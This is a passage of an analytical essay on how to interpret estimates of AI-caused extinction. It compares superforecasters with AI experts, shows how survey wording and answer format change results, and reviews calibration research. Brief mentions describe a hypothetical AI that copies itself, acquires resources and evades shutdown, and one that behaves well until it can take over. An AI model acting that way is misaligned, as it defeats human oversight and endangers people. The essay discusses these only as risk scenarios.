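| Group | AI extinction by 2050 | AI extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| All superforecasters (88) | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Superforecasters in the top fifth for predicting others (16) | 0.002% | 0.088% |
| All AI experts (29) | 1.1% | 3% |
| AI experts in the top fifth for predicting others (5) | 0.08% | 0.24% |

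Hadshar thinks the superforecasters' better reciprocal scores would justify giving more weight to their low estimates if such scores turn out to track accuracy. Hadshar's reason for doubt is that superforecasters beat the experts only at predicting other superforecasters, while the two groups were about equally good at predicting experts. Superforecasters are a small community whose members have spent years discussing forecasts with each other, so they may simply know how the others think.

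This result could also arise without any skill at judging AI, because people tend to assume that others think somewhat as they do. Suppose a group's median estimate is 0.4 per cent, and two members try to guess it. Each guesses the geometric midpoint between the true median and their own estimate. A member who believes 10 per cent will guess 2 per cent, five times the median. A member who believes 0.2 per cent will guess 0.28 per cent, only 30 per cent below the median, and will score better just for having started closer to it. Karger and colleagues did find that strong believers in AI risk overestimated other people's long-range forecasts.

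### What had happened by 2025

By mid-2025, the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares them with the forecasts. Four of these outcomes concerned AI progress: scores on three standard tests of language models, and an AI system reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading competition for school pupils. The table shows the probability each group had given to each of these four outcomes.

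| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more than the experts. If the four results were independent, multiplying their ratios would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But all four share one cause, the rapid improvement of language models, so the real ratio is much lower, perhaps nearer to the 4 to 1 from the Olympiad result alone.

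Over all 38 questions, however, the two groups were about equally accurate. The experts had expected faster change in other fields too, and there their forecasts were further off than the superforecasters'. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts also expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year. Superforecasters expected 0.32 million, and the actual amount was 0.01 million.

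A listener can't prefer the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38 per cent on the grounds that superforecasters are better at this kind of forecasting. Their reputation comes from forecasting politics and economics a few months ahead. On questions about technology and politics a few years ahead, they had no measurable advantage over specialists, though both groups easily beat educated members of the public.

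The institute also checked whether the participants who had been more accurate by 2025 gave higher or lower estimates of the long-range risks. The correlations between accuracy and risk estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

This is weaker evidence than it sounds, partly because 38 questions measure skill only roughly. With 169 people, a correlation has to be above about 0.15 to be statistically significant. If only a quarter of the variation in scores reflected lasting skill and the rest was luck, a true correlation of 0.3 would shrink to 0.15 in the data, and the institute could easily have missed it. The participants were also a select group with similar abilities, which makes any effect of skill harder to detect.

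A larger problem is that the institute could only compare short-range accuracy with long-range beliefs, since nobody knows who is right about 2100. The correlation between the two could be zero even if skill carried over perfectly. For example, the most accurate forecasters might all give a correct figure of 1 per cent, while half of the least accurate give 0.01 per cent and the other half give 10 per cent. The accurate forecasters would be right, but accuracy would not be associated with higher or lower estimates. Closer agreement among the most accurate forecasters than among the least accurate would be a sign that skill had carried over, but a comparison of typical estimates can't reveal it.

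Given the null result, neither camp can cite its tournament record to claim that the most accurate near-term forecasters were on its side.

Another limitation of the scores is that individual forecasters did no better than two simple rules, predicting no change and predicting that current trends would continue. The rules did well because many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or things that change slowly. Someone who always expects the world to stay much the same would score well on such questions and would also give a low p(doom), whether or not AI is dangerous.

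The superforecasters' mistakes about AI progress might be a reason to raise their extinction estimate, and a survey the institute ran after the tournament gives some idea of how far. The institute asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI cheap and capable enough to replace human labour fully, would exist by 2070. The superforecasters who answered raised their median estimate of extinction by 2100 from 0.225 to 1 per cent, and the experts raised theirs from 2 to 6 per cent, so the gap fell from ninefold to sixfold. When the institute asked about AI that makes the world economy grow by 15 per cent in a year, the superforecasters said 1 per cent and the experts 3. So superforecasters who accepted that AI was coming much sooner than expected would still typically put the risk several times lower than experts do.

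### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried people

Scott Alexander suggested that many people in the tournament had barely encountered the arguments about AI extinction before, and that a couple of months, split with a dozen other questions, was too little time to absorb them. In April and May 2023 the institute tried again with fewer people and one subject. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes eight weeks of reading, video calls and written debate between 11 people sceptical of AI risk and 11 concerned about it. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The concerned participants were all AI specialists, recommended by people in effective altruism, including staff at Open Philanthropy, the charitable funder that paid for the project. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on it, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

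Both sides estimated the chance that by 2100 AI would cause extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent, and the concerned group's fell from 25 to 20 per cent. The sceptics had little to do with the concerned group's drop. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4.

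Rosenberg and colleagues think they can rule out misunderstanding as the main cause of the disagreement, because each side could summarise the other's arguments well. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary on the Effective Altruism Forum was less sure, because the sceptics' summary of the concerned position left out the argument the concerned group had put first. That argument is that survival requires many things to go right, some of them unlikely. The omission was serious because this is also Nate Soares's main argument.

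The researchers had hoped to trace the disagreement to different expectations about the next few years, which events would then settle. They asked participants to find "cruxes", questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar body would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would be expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents' estimates from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

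The expected change is so small because the sceptics would change their minds substantially only after a finding they think very unlikely. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, the institute's research director, says the sceptics gave such a finding only about a 1 per cent chance, but would raise their estimate of catastrophe from 0.1 to 1 per cent if it came. If it didn't come, their estimate would fall only to about 0.09 per cent, because the two possible estimates, weighted by their probabilities, must average to the current 0.1 per cent (0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.091 ≈ 0.1).

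Better questions might do more. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters and produced 75 candidate questions. But the institute notes that people who disagree this much are unlikely to find a single question whose answer would bring them together, because if they expected it to, they would already disagree less.

The groups were much closer on the distant future. Both thought it about 90 per cent likely that by 2100 AI would outperform people in nearly all economically important mental work. The sceptics saw a 30 per cent chance, and the concerned group a 40 per cent chance, that within the next thousand years AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make people's lives very bad. But the median sceptic expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2450, while the median concerned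 participant expected this in 2045. So a sceptic who says "0.12 per cent by 2100" may still think AI is quite likely to go badly, only much later and not necessarily by killing everyone. Several sceptics said that even a 1 per cent risk was high.

Rosenberg and colleagues trace the rest of the disagreement to general outlook. Sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while concerned participants started from what happened to large mammals on most continents when humans arrived. The concerned group also put more trust in multi-step theoretical arguments. This kind of outlook extends beyond AI, since people in the 2022 tournament who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for pandemics and nuclear war.

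A commenter on the institute's summary suggests that the concerned side has to argue from theory because it is predicting a break with the past, while sceptics can point to the past. Another commenter replies that this is probably right, but that the sceptics' resistance should still count heavily. This commenter argues that if an argument fails to persuade clever people chosen for their record of prediction, it probably isn't strong enough to overcome the general rule that long arguments about the future are wrong. The 2025 results weaken that reply. Most of these sceptics were superforecasters, and superforecasters were no more accurate than specialists over three years and less accurate about AI. The sceptics are informed, so their resistance is still some evidence against the argument, but they have no proven skill at this kind of question.

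### The estimates in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute now regularly polls a larger group, its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, it asked the panel about the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe in which more than a tenth of humanity dies within five years. According to the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, respondents considered two scenarios for 2030. In the slow one, AI is only a capable assistant, and in the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best people at mental and physical tasks.

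Tournament participants had answered questions about the same kind of catastrophe, so the table includes their figures too. The last row comes from the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), whose forecasters are AI models. All figures are medians.

| Forecasters | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI experts, 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
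| Panel experts, 2026 | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Panel experts, 2026, if progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Panel experts, 2026, if progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| AI models (AIRO), September 2026 | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

The estimates of 12 and 5 per cent by 2100 come from different experts, and many of the 2022 group had links to effective altruism, so the fall doesn't mean that experts have become less worried. Comparisons within the panel are safer, and its estimate changes fivefold with the pace of AI progress. A commentator who says "5 per cent" without saying how fast they expect AI to improve has therefore left out a major assumption.

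The Forecasting Research Institute's Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO) began in September 2026. It takes the median forecast of four leading models, which at launch were GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro from OpenAI and Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 from Anthropic (Forecasting Research Institute, *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts*, 2026). Every week, each model searches the web, reads what it finds and submits probabilities with a short explanation (Forecasting Research Institute, *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)*, 2026). For 2050, the models' probabilities ranged from 1.5 per cent (Opus 5) to 7.5 per cent (GPT-6 Astra).

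The case for listening to AI forecasters is their skill on ordinary questions. In July 2026 an AI model matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, the institute's own test. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of such results, cautions against trusting results on events that had already happened, because information about the outcome can leak into what the model reads. Trading profits are harder to explain that way. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports a start-up founder's claim that the company's system turned $35 into $2 million on a prediction market in seven months.

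As with people, it is unclear whether an AI with an excellent short-range forecasting record can also forecast AI catastrophe well. The models aren't a new source of evidence either, since they learned from human writing and can look up earlier estimates. Their figures are close to those of the 2022 experts, which could mean that the models reached similar conclusions independently or that they had read the experts' estimates.

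### Testing large risks with small ones

AIRO also forecasts less extreme disasters, and Harford hoped these forecasts would reveal something about the larger ones. They can certainly help to test the forecasters. It would take a thousand or more questions about unlikely events to tell a forecaster who exaggerates small risks from one who doesn't. People would find answering that many very tedious, but AI models could do it.

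Small disasters are less useful for deciding between the worried and the unworried. In the 2026 panel, the median expert gave a 62 per cent chance, and the median superforecaster a 70 per cent chance, that by 2050 AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. If such an event happens, it will favour the superforecasters by only 1.13 to 1 and provide almost no evidence about whose view of extinction is better.

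Forecasts from different groups of experts conflict more sharply. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Westerman and colleagues asked 272 experts in late 2025 about 24 kinds of AI risk. The experts gave 18 of them a more than 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, within five years. If those 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe by late 2030 would be at least 85 per cent. The panel's experts gave a one in four chance that the 50-death event would come by 2031 if it came at all, which implies a probability of about 16 per cent. The definitions differ, and a single event could count under several of the 18 risks. But unless the overlap is very large, at least one of these groups is badly calibrated, and people will be able to tell which within a few years.

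A second use of small disasters is to extrapolate from them, as astronomers do with asteroids. The sizes of wars and earthquakes roughly follow a power law, in which the number of events that kill at least *x* people is proportional to *x* to the power −α. Suppose AI accidents also follow a power law, and that ten of them kill at least 1,000 people each by 2050. A tenth of humanity is about 800 million people, or 800,000 times as many. If α is 0.5, the expected number of accidents that large is 10/√800,000, or about 0.011, which gives a chance of roughly 1.1 per cent. If α is 1, the chance is about 0.001 per cent. Ten accidents would be too few to estimate α precisely. An estimate of 0.5 would have a standard error of about 0.16, and a change of that size in α changes the expected number almost ninefold.

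On AIRO's scale, an incident counts if it causes a given number of deaths or equivalent economic damage, with 100,000 deaths equal to $220 billion. A cyberattack that killed nobody could therefore reach the 100,000-death level. A forecaster might predict such attacks very well and still know little about what causes deaths.

Extrapolating from small disasters to large ones also works only if they have the same causes. Many minor accidents from buggy software would reveal little about a system that behaves well until it is powerful enough to take over, a danger Bensinger illustrates by comparison with a general planning a coup. If that is the danger, a decade without incidents is weak evidence of safety.

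Small disasters could make a large one less likely. Some of the panel's forecasters expected early accidents to lead to protective rules before anything could kill a tenth of humanity, and three of the concerned participants in 2023 had already lowered their estimates because governments were paying attention. Other people would see the same accidents as proof that nobody can control these systems. A commentator with a p(doom) of 10 per cent could say now how much an AI accident that killed a thousand people would raise or lower it.

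## How far the wording of the question moves the answer

People can sensibly update their p(doom) after an accident or other news only if it reflects a settled belief. If someone says 10 per cent but would have said 1 per cent to a slightly different question, it is hard to know which figure the news should change. Researchers have tested this by asking about extinction in different ways, and the public's answers changed greatly.

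### Two per cent or one in 30 million

Alongside its 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 912 college graduates. They answered in percentages, and their median probability of extinction caused by AI fell between those of the tournament's superforecasters and experts. The institute then surveyed the same group again and showed them ten examples of known probabilities. These included a coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). This time they answered by filling in the X in "a 1-in-X chance".

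| Outcome by 2100 | Median as a percentage | Median as odds, after the examples | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

With eight billion people alive, a 2 per cent chance of extinction means 160 million expected deaths, and one in 30 million means fewer than 300. The rule for AI companies in the earlier example was worth its cost above 0.2 per cent, so it would pass easily at 2 per cent and fall far short at one in 30 million.

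The institute changed the format and the examples at the same time. *Experimental Tests of Risk Ladders in the Elicitation of Perceived Likelihood* (2015) helps separate their effects. In its three studies, people gave very different estimates for rare hazards depending on whether they answered as "1 in x" or "x in 100,000", even when they saw comparison risks. The comparisons did reduce gross overestimates, so both changes probably lowered the institute's figures.

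Percentages push up estimates of rare events partly because the small numbers that come to mind are 1, 2 and 5, and few people would think of writing 0.0001 per cent. A commenter on the institute's announcement suggests that people mostly see percentages in contexts such as elections and "1 in X" in contexts such as lotteries, so they infer from the format what sort of answer is normal. Mistakes about rare events are also mostly overestimates, since there is hardly any room below one in a million and a great deal above it. If 98 out of 100 people answer "zero" and two carelessly answer "50", the average is 1 per cent.

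The odds aren't necessarily closer to what people believe. When the institute removed the lowest examples from its list, several people chose the lowest one left. In the interview that Rodriguez and Harris published, Ezra Karger of the institute said that these people might be badly calibrated or might only mean that the risk is very low. Someone who picks the lowest example on whatever list they see has a fairly stable opinion, but that opinion isn't a probability.

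Karger said in 2024 that the institute had not yet tried this on superforecasters or experts. A colleague expected a smaller effect in those groups, because most of the experts already had views on the subject and superforecasters are used to probabilities. The commenter replied that a much smaller effect could still change estimates a thousandfold. The institute was also testing formats on questions with known answers, such as an American's chance of dying from a bee or wasp sting. Early results from a few hundred people suggested that some formats produce more accurate answers than others.

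### What 2,778 researchers said

The best evidence on experts comes from a survey that AI Impacts ran in autumn 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the answers of 2,778 researchers who had recently published at six leading AI venues. Participants answered a general question about the long-run effects of AI that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. They also got one of three questions, chosen at random, about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment".

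| What the question asked about | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances causing extinction or disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causing it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances causing it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| "Extremely bad" long-run effects, such as extinction, if such AI exists | 2,704 | 5% | 9.0% |

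Losing control of AI is one way in which AI advances could cause extinction, so the second question should not get a higher answer than the first. But the median answer to the second was twice as high, as it had been in 2022. The doubling exaggerates the difference, because 51.4 per cent of researchers answered 10 per cent or more on the second question, just enough to put the median at 10 per cent. The gap between the means is smaller, but still larger than chance would usually produce.

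The last row has the lowest mean, even though it covers any extremely bad outcome and assumes that very capable AI exists, which should if anything make its figures the highest. Largely the same researchers answered each question, so a difference in respondents can't explain this. It is probably because, for this question, they had to divide 100 per cent among five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad, so raising the figure for one meant lowering it for others.

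Wording had a larger effect on the dates researchers gave. Their combined forecast gave machines a 50 per cent chance of being able to do every *task* better than people by 2047, but of being able to do every *occupation* only by 2116. The forecast for the first milestone reached 50 per cent 17 years out among researchers asked to name the year for a given probability, and 34 years out among those asked to name the probability for a given year.

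Grace and colleagues consider the researchers' extinction answers mostly consistent, and they are more consistent than the public's. Changing the question changed the researchers' mean answer by a factor of about two. This suggests that many of them have a rough belief, although nobody gave them lottery-style odds to choose from.

The means are far above the medians because a minority gave very high answers. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the middle 90 per cent of answers to the first question ran from 0 to 70 per cent. A journalist could therefore truthfully report either that the typical researcher says 5 per cent or that the average answer is 16 per cent. Kauk put the same question to 241 language models and got a median of 10 per cent, with nine in ten models between 3.5 and 15.8 per cent. But Kauk used only one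 prompt, so the models' agreement doesn't show that their answers would stay at 10 per cent if the wording changed.

Only 15 per cent of the researchers AI Impacts contacted took part. Worried researchers may have been more likely to answer, but the invitations described the topic only as the future of AI progress and offered $50. Only about one participant in ten had thought "a great deal" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Researchers in industry and those with at least 1,000 citations were less likely to respond, although industry and academic respondents gave the same median probability of extinction.

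A moderate bias in who responded would change the results but not overturn them. The share of respondents who gave a probability of at least 10 per cent was 41 per cent on the extinction question where it was lowest. If researchers with that view were one and a half times as likely to respond as everyone else, the true share would be about 32 per cent.

### When 50 per cent means "no idea"

Some high answers may not be probabilities. Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin (1999) found suspiciously many answers of exactly 50 per cent in surveys about unlikely events, such as dying from breast cancer. The surplus appeared when people could write in any number, but not when they chose from a scale with explicit options. Bruine de Bruin, Fischbeck and colleagues (2002), in *What Number is “Fifty‐Fifty”?*, attribute it to the everyday phrase "fifty-fifty", which people use to say that they have no idea.

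The AI Impacts extinction questions also let people write in any number. If one researcher in ten had written "50" on the first question to mean "I don't know", leaving those answers out would lower the mean from 16.2 to 12.4 per cent but probably barely change the median. That is a good reason to prefer the median, but it doesn't help interpret a single speaker's "50". An interviewer could use a follow-up question from a 2012 study. *Measuring risk perceptions* (Bruine de Bruin and Carman, 2012) asked 1,020 people for their chances of living or dying in the next ten years, and then whether their answer was a good estimate or they didn't know.

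Listeners also default to 50%. *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021), which reports an experiment with 1,202 people, found that listeners did this less when probabilities were given in numbers than in words alone.

### An audience at Harvard

Answers can change a lot when researchers adapt a question for a new audience. For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, a survey from March 2026, Kestin and Soares (2026) polled people who came to hear Nate Soares speak at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They used the first AI Impacts question but told people to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention". Among the 89 people who answered both before and after the event, the mean beforehand was 50.5 per cent, three times the AI researchers' mean.

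Kestin and Soares give several likely reasons for the gap. The audience had chosen to attend and differed from AI researchers in other ways. The added assumption may have raised the answers. Audience members chose from seven ranges instead of writing a number. AI had also advanced a good deal since 2023.

The audience probably explains much of it. Kestin and Soares also asked whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, using the same wording as a 2023 poll of US voters. Before the talk, 93 per cent of the audience agreed, compared with 70 per cent of the voters. So the audience was unusually worried, although some of the difference could reflect the passage of time.

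The ranges have a smaller effect, at least on the arithmetic. Kestin and Soares counted each answer as the midpoint of its range, which can raise an answer by at most ten points, and the gap is 34 points. But the options may have influenced what people chose. The middle one, "40–60% (roughly a coin flip)", was an inviting choice for anyone with no idea, and only 17 per cent of the audience were very or completely confident in their answer.

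After about an hour of talk and discussion, the mean rose to 56.9 per cent. Of the 15 people who had previously heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates. Of the ten who called themselves experts, eight kept theirs and two lowered them. The groups are small, and hearing an argument is a better reason to change an estimate than seeing a new answer format. Still, the pattern fits the idea that people who know the arguments have firmer estimates.

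### One belief, three numbers

People can also give different numbers without changing their beliefs, because "doom" has several meanings. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates from 11 well-known people together, while noting that the definition varies between extinction, existential catastrophe and permanent disempowerment. Field defines p(doom) as the chance of an existential catastrophe, which some people could survive. Other people also count lesser disasters, such as one that kills a tenth of humanity.

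The time span also varies. Evan Hubinger's figure covers ten years, while the podcaster Lex Fridman, according to King, uses p(doom) to mean the chance that AI ever kills everyone. A commenter on King's post adds that a p(doom) leaves out what people are expected to do about the danger, which makes it sound like a constant of nature.

Someone might hold the following beliefs (the numbers are invented). There is a 30 per cent chance that someone builds a superintelligence within ten years, and an 80 per cent chance by 2100. If that happens while companies do as they like, there is a 25 per cent chance that people soon lose control for good. Strict regulation, which has a 40 per cent chance of being in place, would cut this to 5 per cent. If a superintelligence is built, the overall chance of losing control is therefore 0.6 × 25 + 0.4 × 5, or 17 per cent. If people lose control, there is a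 40 per cent chance that everyone soon dies.

| Meaning of "doom" | Calculation | P(doom) |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills everyone within ten years | 0.30 × 0.17 × 0.40 | 2% |
| AI kills or permanently disempowers everyone by 2100 | 0.80 × 0.17 | 14% |
| The same, assuming that nobody regulates the companies | 0.80 × 0.25 | 20% |

The same person could say "2 per cent" in one interview and "20 per cent" in the next without changing their mind, if the questions were worded differently. Headline writers would probably call them an optimist after the first interview and a pessimist after the second.

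A listener therefore shouldn't read much into the difference between one speaker's 10 per cent and another's 20 unless both were answering the same question. The difference between 1 and 90 per cent is much harder to attribute to wording. The odds are 1 to 99 and 9 to 1, which differ by a factor of almost 900. Going from 2 to 20 per cent in the example multiplies the odds by about 12, and the same change would raise 1 per cent to only about 11. People also don't use 90 per cent to mean "I don't know".

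Very low estimates are less reliable. In the institute's survey, the answer format and the examples accounted for the difference between 2 per cent and one in 30 million, so among people who haven't thought much about AI, a gap between 1 per cent and one in a million may not reflect any disagreement. A listener can check by asking someone who says "1 per cent" whether they would also say "one in a hundred", which is roughly an American's lifetime risk of dying in a car accident. If they then say they meant something far less likely, the original figure came from the percentage scale.

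## How often near-certain forecasts have failed

The answer format may strongly influence a figure like "one in a million", but some people do mean that an event is certain or impossible. Between 1984 and 2004, Philip Tetlock collected forecasts from experts on politics and economics, with 82,361 predictions from 284 experts according to a *New York Times* review of Tetlock and Gardner's *Superforecasting* (2015). Events that the experts gave little or no chance happened about 15 per cent of the time, and their "sure things" failed to happen about 27 per cent of the time.

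The coarse answer scale explains only a little of the error. Collins writes in *Expert Political Judgment* that each question had three possible outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position, and that the experts rated each from 0 to 10. Someone who was 96 per cent sure would have had to round up to 10, but such rounding could account for a failure rate of at most 5 per cent.

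Experts' style of thinking was the best predictor of their accuracy. Tetlock called experts who applied one big idea to everything "hedgehogs" and those who drew on many ideas "foxes". *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* (Cato Unbound, 2011), an essay by Tetlock and Dan Gardner, reports that hedgehogs were far more likely to call something "certain" or "impossible" and did worse than random guessing. Foxes did somewhat better than guessing. *Philip Tetlock’s Long Now Talk* (Overcoming Bias) reports that foxes also made fewer extreme predictions, and that the ones they made were better calibrated.

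The experts with the worst judgement tended to get the most attention. In Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), experts who weighed both sides of a question were less overconfident (a correlation of 0.37) and got less attention (0.28). Tetlock thinks confident experts attract journalists and seek them out. In an interview with Knowledge at Wharton (*Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*), he says that an expert who wants media attention should not be diffident.

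Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, reject the common claim that Tetlock's study proved experts predict no better than a chimpanzee throwing darts. Experts beat chance most easily on questions about the next year, and their accuracy approached chance three to five years out. An Econlib article (2005) adds that Tetlock asked about controversial questions, so his study didn't show that experts are overconfident about the core findings of their fields. This is a fair defence of an AI researcher who is certain how a training method works, but not of one who is certain about extinction, which is a highly controversial question.

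### Outside the study

Psychologists find the same fault in people who aren't pundits. In *The Trouble with Overconfidence* (2008), Don Moore and Paul Healy call it overprecision, meaning too much certainty that one's beliefs are correct. A typical experiment asks people for a range that they are 90 per cent sure contains a number such as the length of the Nile. Moore and Healy report that such ranges contain the right answer less than half the time.

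People seem to be most overconfident when they estimate ranges. When researchers instead ask how confident people are in an answer, the average gap between confidence and accuracy is about nine percentage points, according to a review cited in *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017). Some professionals do much worse. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than 40 NATO allies and partners judged how likely various statements were to be true. Most of the statements were about current facts, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined, but the officials were just as overconfident about future events. According to the study, 96 per cent of them would have scored better if they had been less certain in every judgement.

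These were quick answers to a survey, and careful forecasts can err in the opposite direction. The same article cites an analysis of 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts, which found that the analysts were systematically underconfident.

### Forecasters who knew they would be scored

Moore and colleagues examined 494,552 forecasts that 2,860 volunteers made for the Good Judgment Project. They took the outcome each forecaster thought most likely and compared its stated probability with how often such forecasts came true. On average the volunteers were 65.4 per cent confident and 63.3 per cent correct, making them about as well calibrated as weather forecasters. The table compares their most confident forecasts with those of the other two groups.

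| Group | Forecast or judgement | How often it happened or was true |
|---|---|---|
| Tetlock's experts | "Sure thing" | about 73% |
| Tetlock's experts | "Little or no chance" | about 15% |
| Security officials | 90% | 57% |
| Security officials | 10% | 32% |
| Good Judgment volunteers | 100% | 84% |
| Good Judgment volunteers | 95% | 90% |

Even in this group, forecasts of 100 per cent came true less often than forecasts of 95 per cent, and the least reliable were those made soon after a question opened. The volunteers who claimed certainty were right about five times for each mistake. Under the logarithmic score, they would have had to be right about 24 times for each mistake to justify forecasting even 99 per cent instead of 90 per cent.

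Forecasts made with certainty failed more often in this tournament than they usually do because of how the questions were chosen. The sponsor rejected questions about events it thought had a chance below 10 or above 90 per cent. Anyone who answered "100 per cent" was therefore claiming certainty about something the question writers considered open. Near-certainty about AI catastrophe is the same kind of claim, so this failure rate is more relevant to it than the rate for easy questions would be.

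Moore and colleagues suspect that the volunteers stayed well calibrated because they were scored, got regular feedback and had little to gain from bold claims. They admit that they can learn little about the cause from their data, since calibration was good from the start and didn't improve with experience. An hour of training did help. Overconfidence was 4.3 points among untrained people working alone and 0.7 points among trained people working in teams. Even two minutes of training made the security officials noticeably less overconfident.

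Both the experts and the officials were wrong more often when they said yes than when they said no. For the experts, this is partly arithmetic, because two of the three outcomes on every question had to fail. The article on the officials treats it as a real bias towards believing false statements. A listener could use this bias against people who are certain of doom or people who are certain of safety by rewording the question, because "people will keep control of a superintelligence" is also a claim that something will happen. The bias is therefore not a good reason to be more suspicious of one group than the other.

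### Why pooled forecasts can be more extreme

The Good Judgment Project won its tournament partly by making forecasts more extreme. Mellers and colleagues explain that its algorithm averaged the forecasters' odds and raised the average to a power. A power above 1 pushes the result towards 0 or 100 per cent. The full algorithm, which also gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, beat a simple average by as much as 60 per cent. In a class published by Edge (2015), Tetlock named this "extremizing algorithm" one of the four main reasons for the team's success.

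Jonathan Baron and colleagues explain why averaged forecasts tend to be too close to 50% in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (2014). Random errors near either end of the scale have more room to go towards the middle than away from it, so they pull the average inwards. Each forecaster also has only part of the information and is rightly cautious about the rest. Ville Satopää and colleagues developed a method that sets how much more extreme to make the combined forecast according to how much the forecasters' information overlaps.

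Suppose three forecasters all start at even odds, and each finds a separate piece of evidence that favours an event by 3 to 1. Each says 75 per cent, so their average is also 75 per cent. But someone who had all three pieces would multiply the three ratios to get odds of 27 to 1, or 96 per cent. The average is too low because it reflects the strength of only one piece of evidence. If all three forecasters had relied on the same newspaper article, however, 75 per cent would be correct.

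None of the three forecasters could justify saying 96 per cent from their own evidence alone. Each has evidence worth 3 to 1, and events backed by that much evidence happen three times in four. A forecaster who had talked to the other two could say 96 per cent, provided that their evidence was separate. Worried colleagues add little to an AI commentator's evidence if they have all read the same essays, though the commentator may still feel entitled to similar confidence.

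Pushing a pooled forecast towards the nearest end of the scale can also move it in the wrong direction when the event is rare. Suppose the three forecasters had started at 1 per cent instead of 50. With the same evidence, each would say about 3 per cent, and someone with all of it would say 21 per cent. An algorithm that cubed the average odds would push 3 per cent down to 0.003 per cent. The right correction moves the forecast further from the forecasters' starting point, so merging scattered information requires knowing that point, as Tetlock and colleagues note. Nobody knows it for AI extinction, so it would be a mistake to extremize a set of low p(doom) estimates into a near-zero one.

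### What one near-certain statement says about the speaker

Suppose, for illustration, that 30 per cent of unreliable commentators and 10 per cent of reliable ones state near-certainty about AI. By Bayes' rule, hearing one such statement should divide a listener's odds that the speaker is reliable by three. A listener who was 70 per cent sure that the speaker was reliable (odds of 7 to 3) should become 44 per cent sure (7 to 9), and one who was 90 per cent sure should become 75 per cent sure.

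Hearing the same person repeat a claim of near-certainty on another programme adds almost no evidence about their reliability. A refusal to claim near-certainty is also weak evidence. Ninety per cent of reliable commentators and 70 per cent of unreliable ones refuse, so a listener who was 70 per cent confident that a commentator was reliable would become only 75 per cent confident after hearing a refusal.

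A scored record changes the result a great deal. Suppose that near-certain forecasts come true 97 per cent of the time for a reliable commentator and 80 per cent for an unreliable one. The 80 per cent figure is between the rates for Tetlock's experts and the Good Judgment volunteers who claimed certainty. Suppose also that the speaker has made 20 such forecasts, on independent questions where either kind of commentator would have been near-certain.

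| Record on 20 near-certain forecasts | Trust before the statement about AI | Trust after it |
|---|---|---|
| None available | 70% | 44% |
| All 20 came true | 99% | 97% |
| 19 came true | 93% | 82% |
| 18 came true | 63% | 36% |

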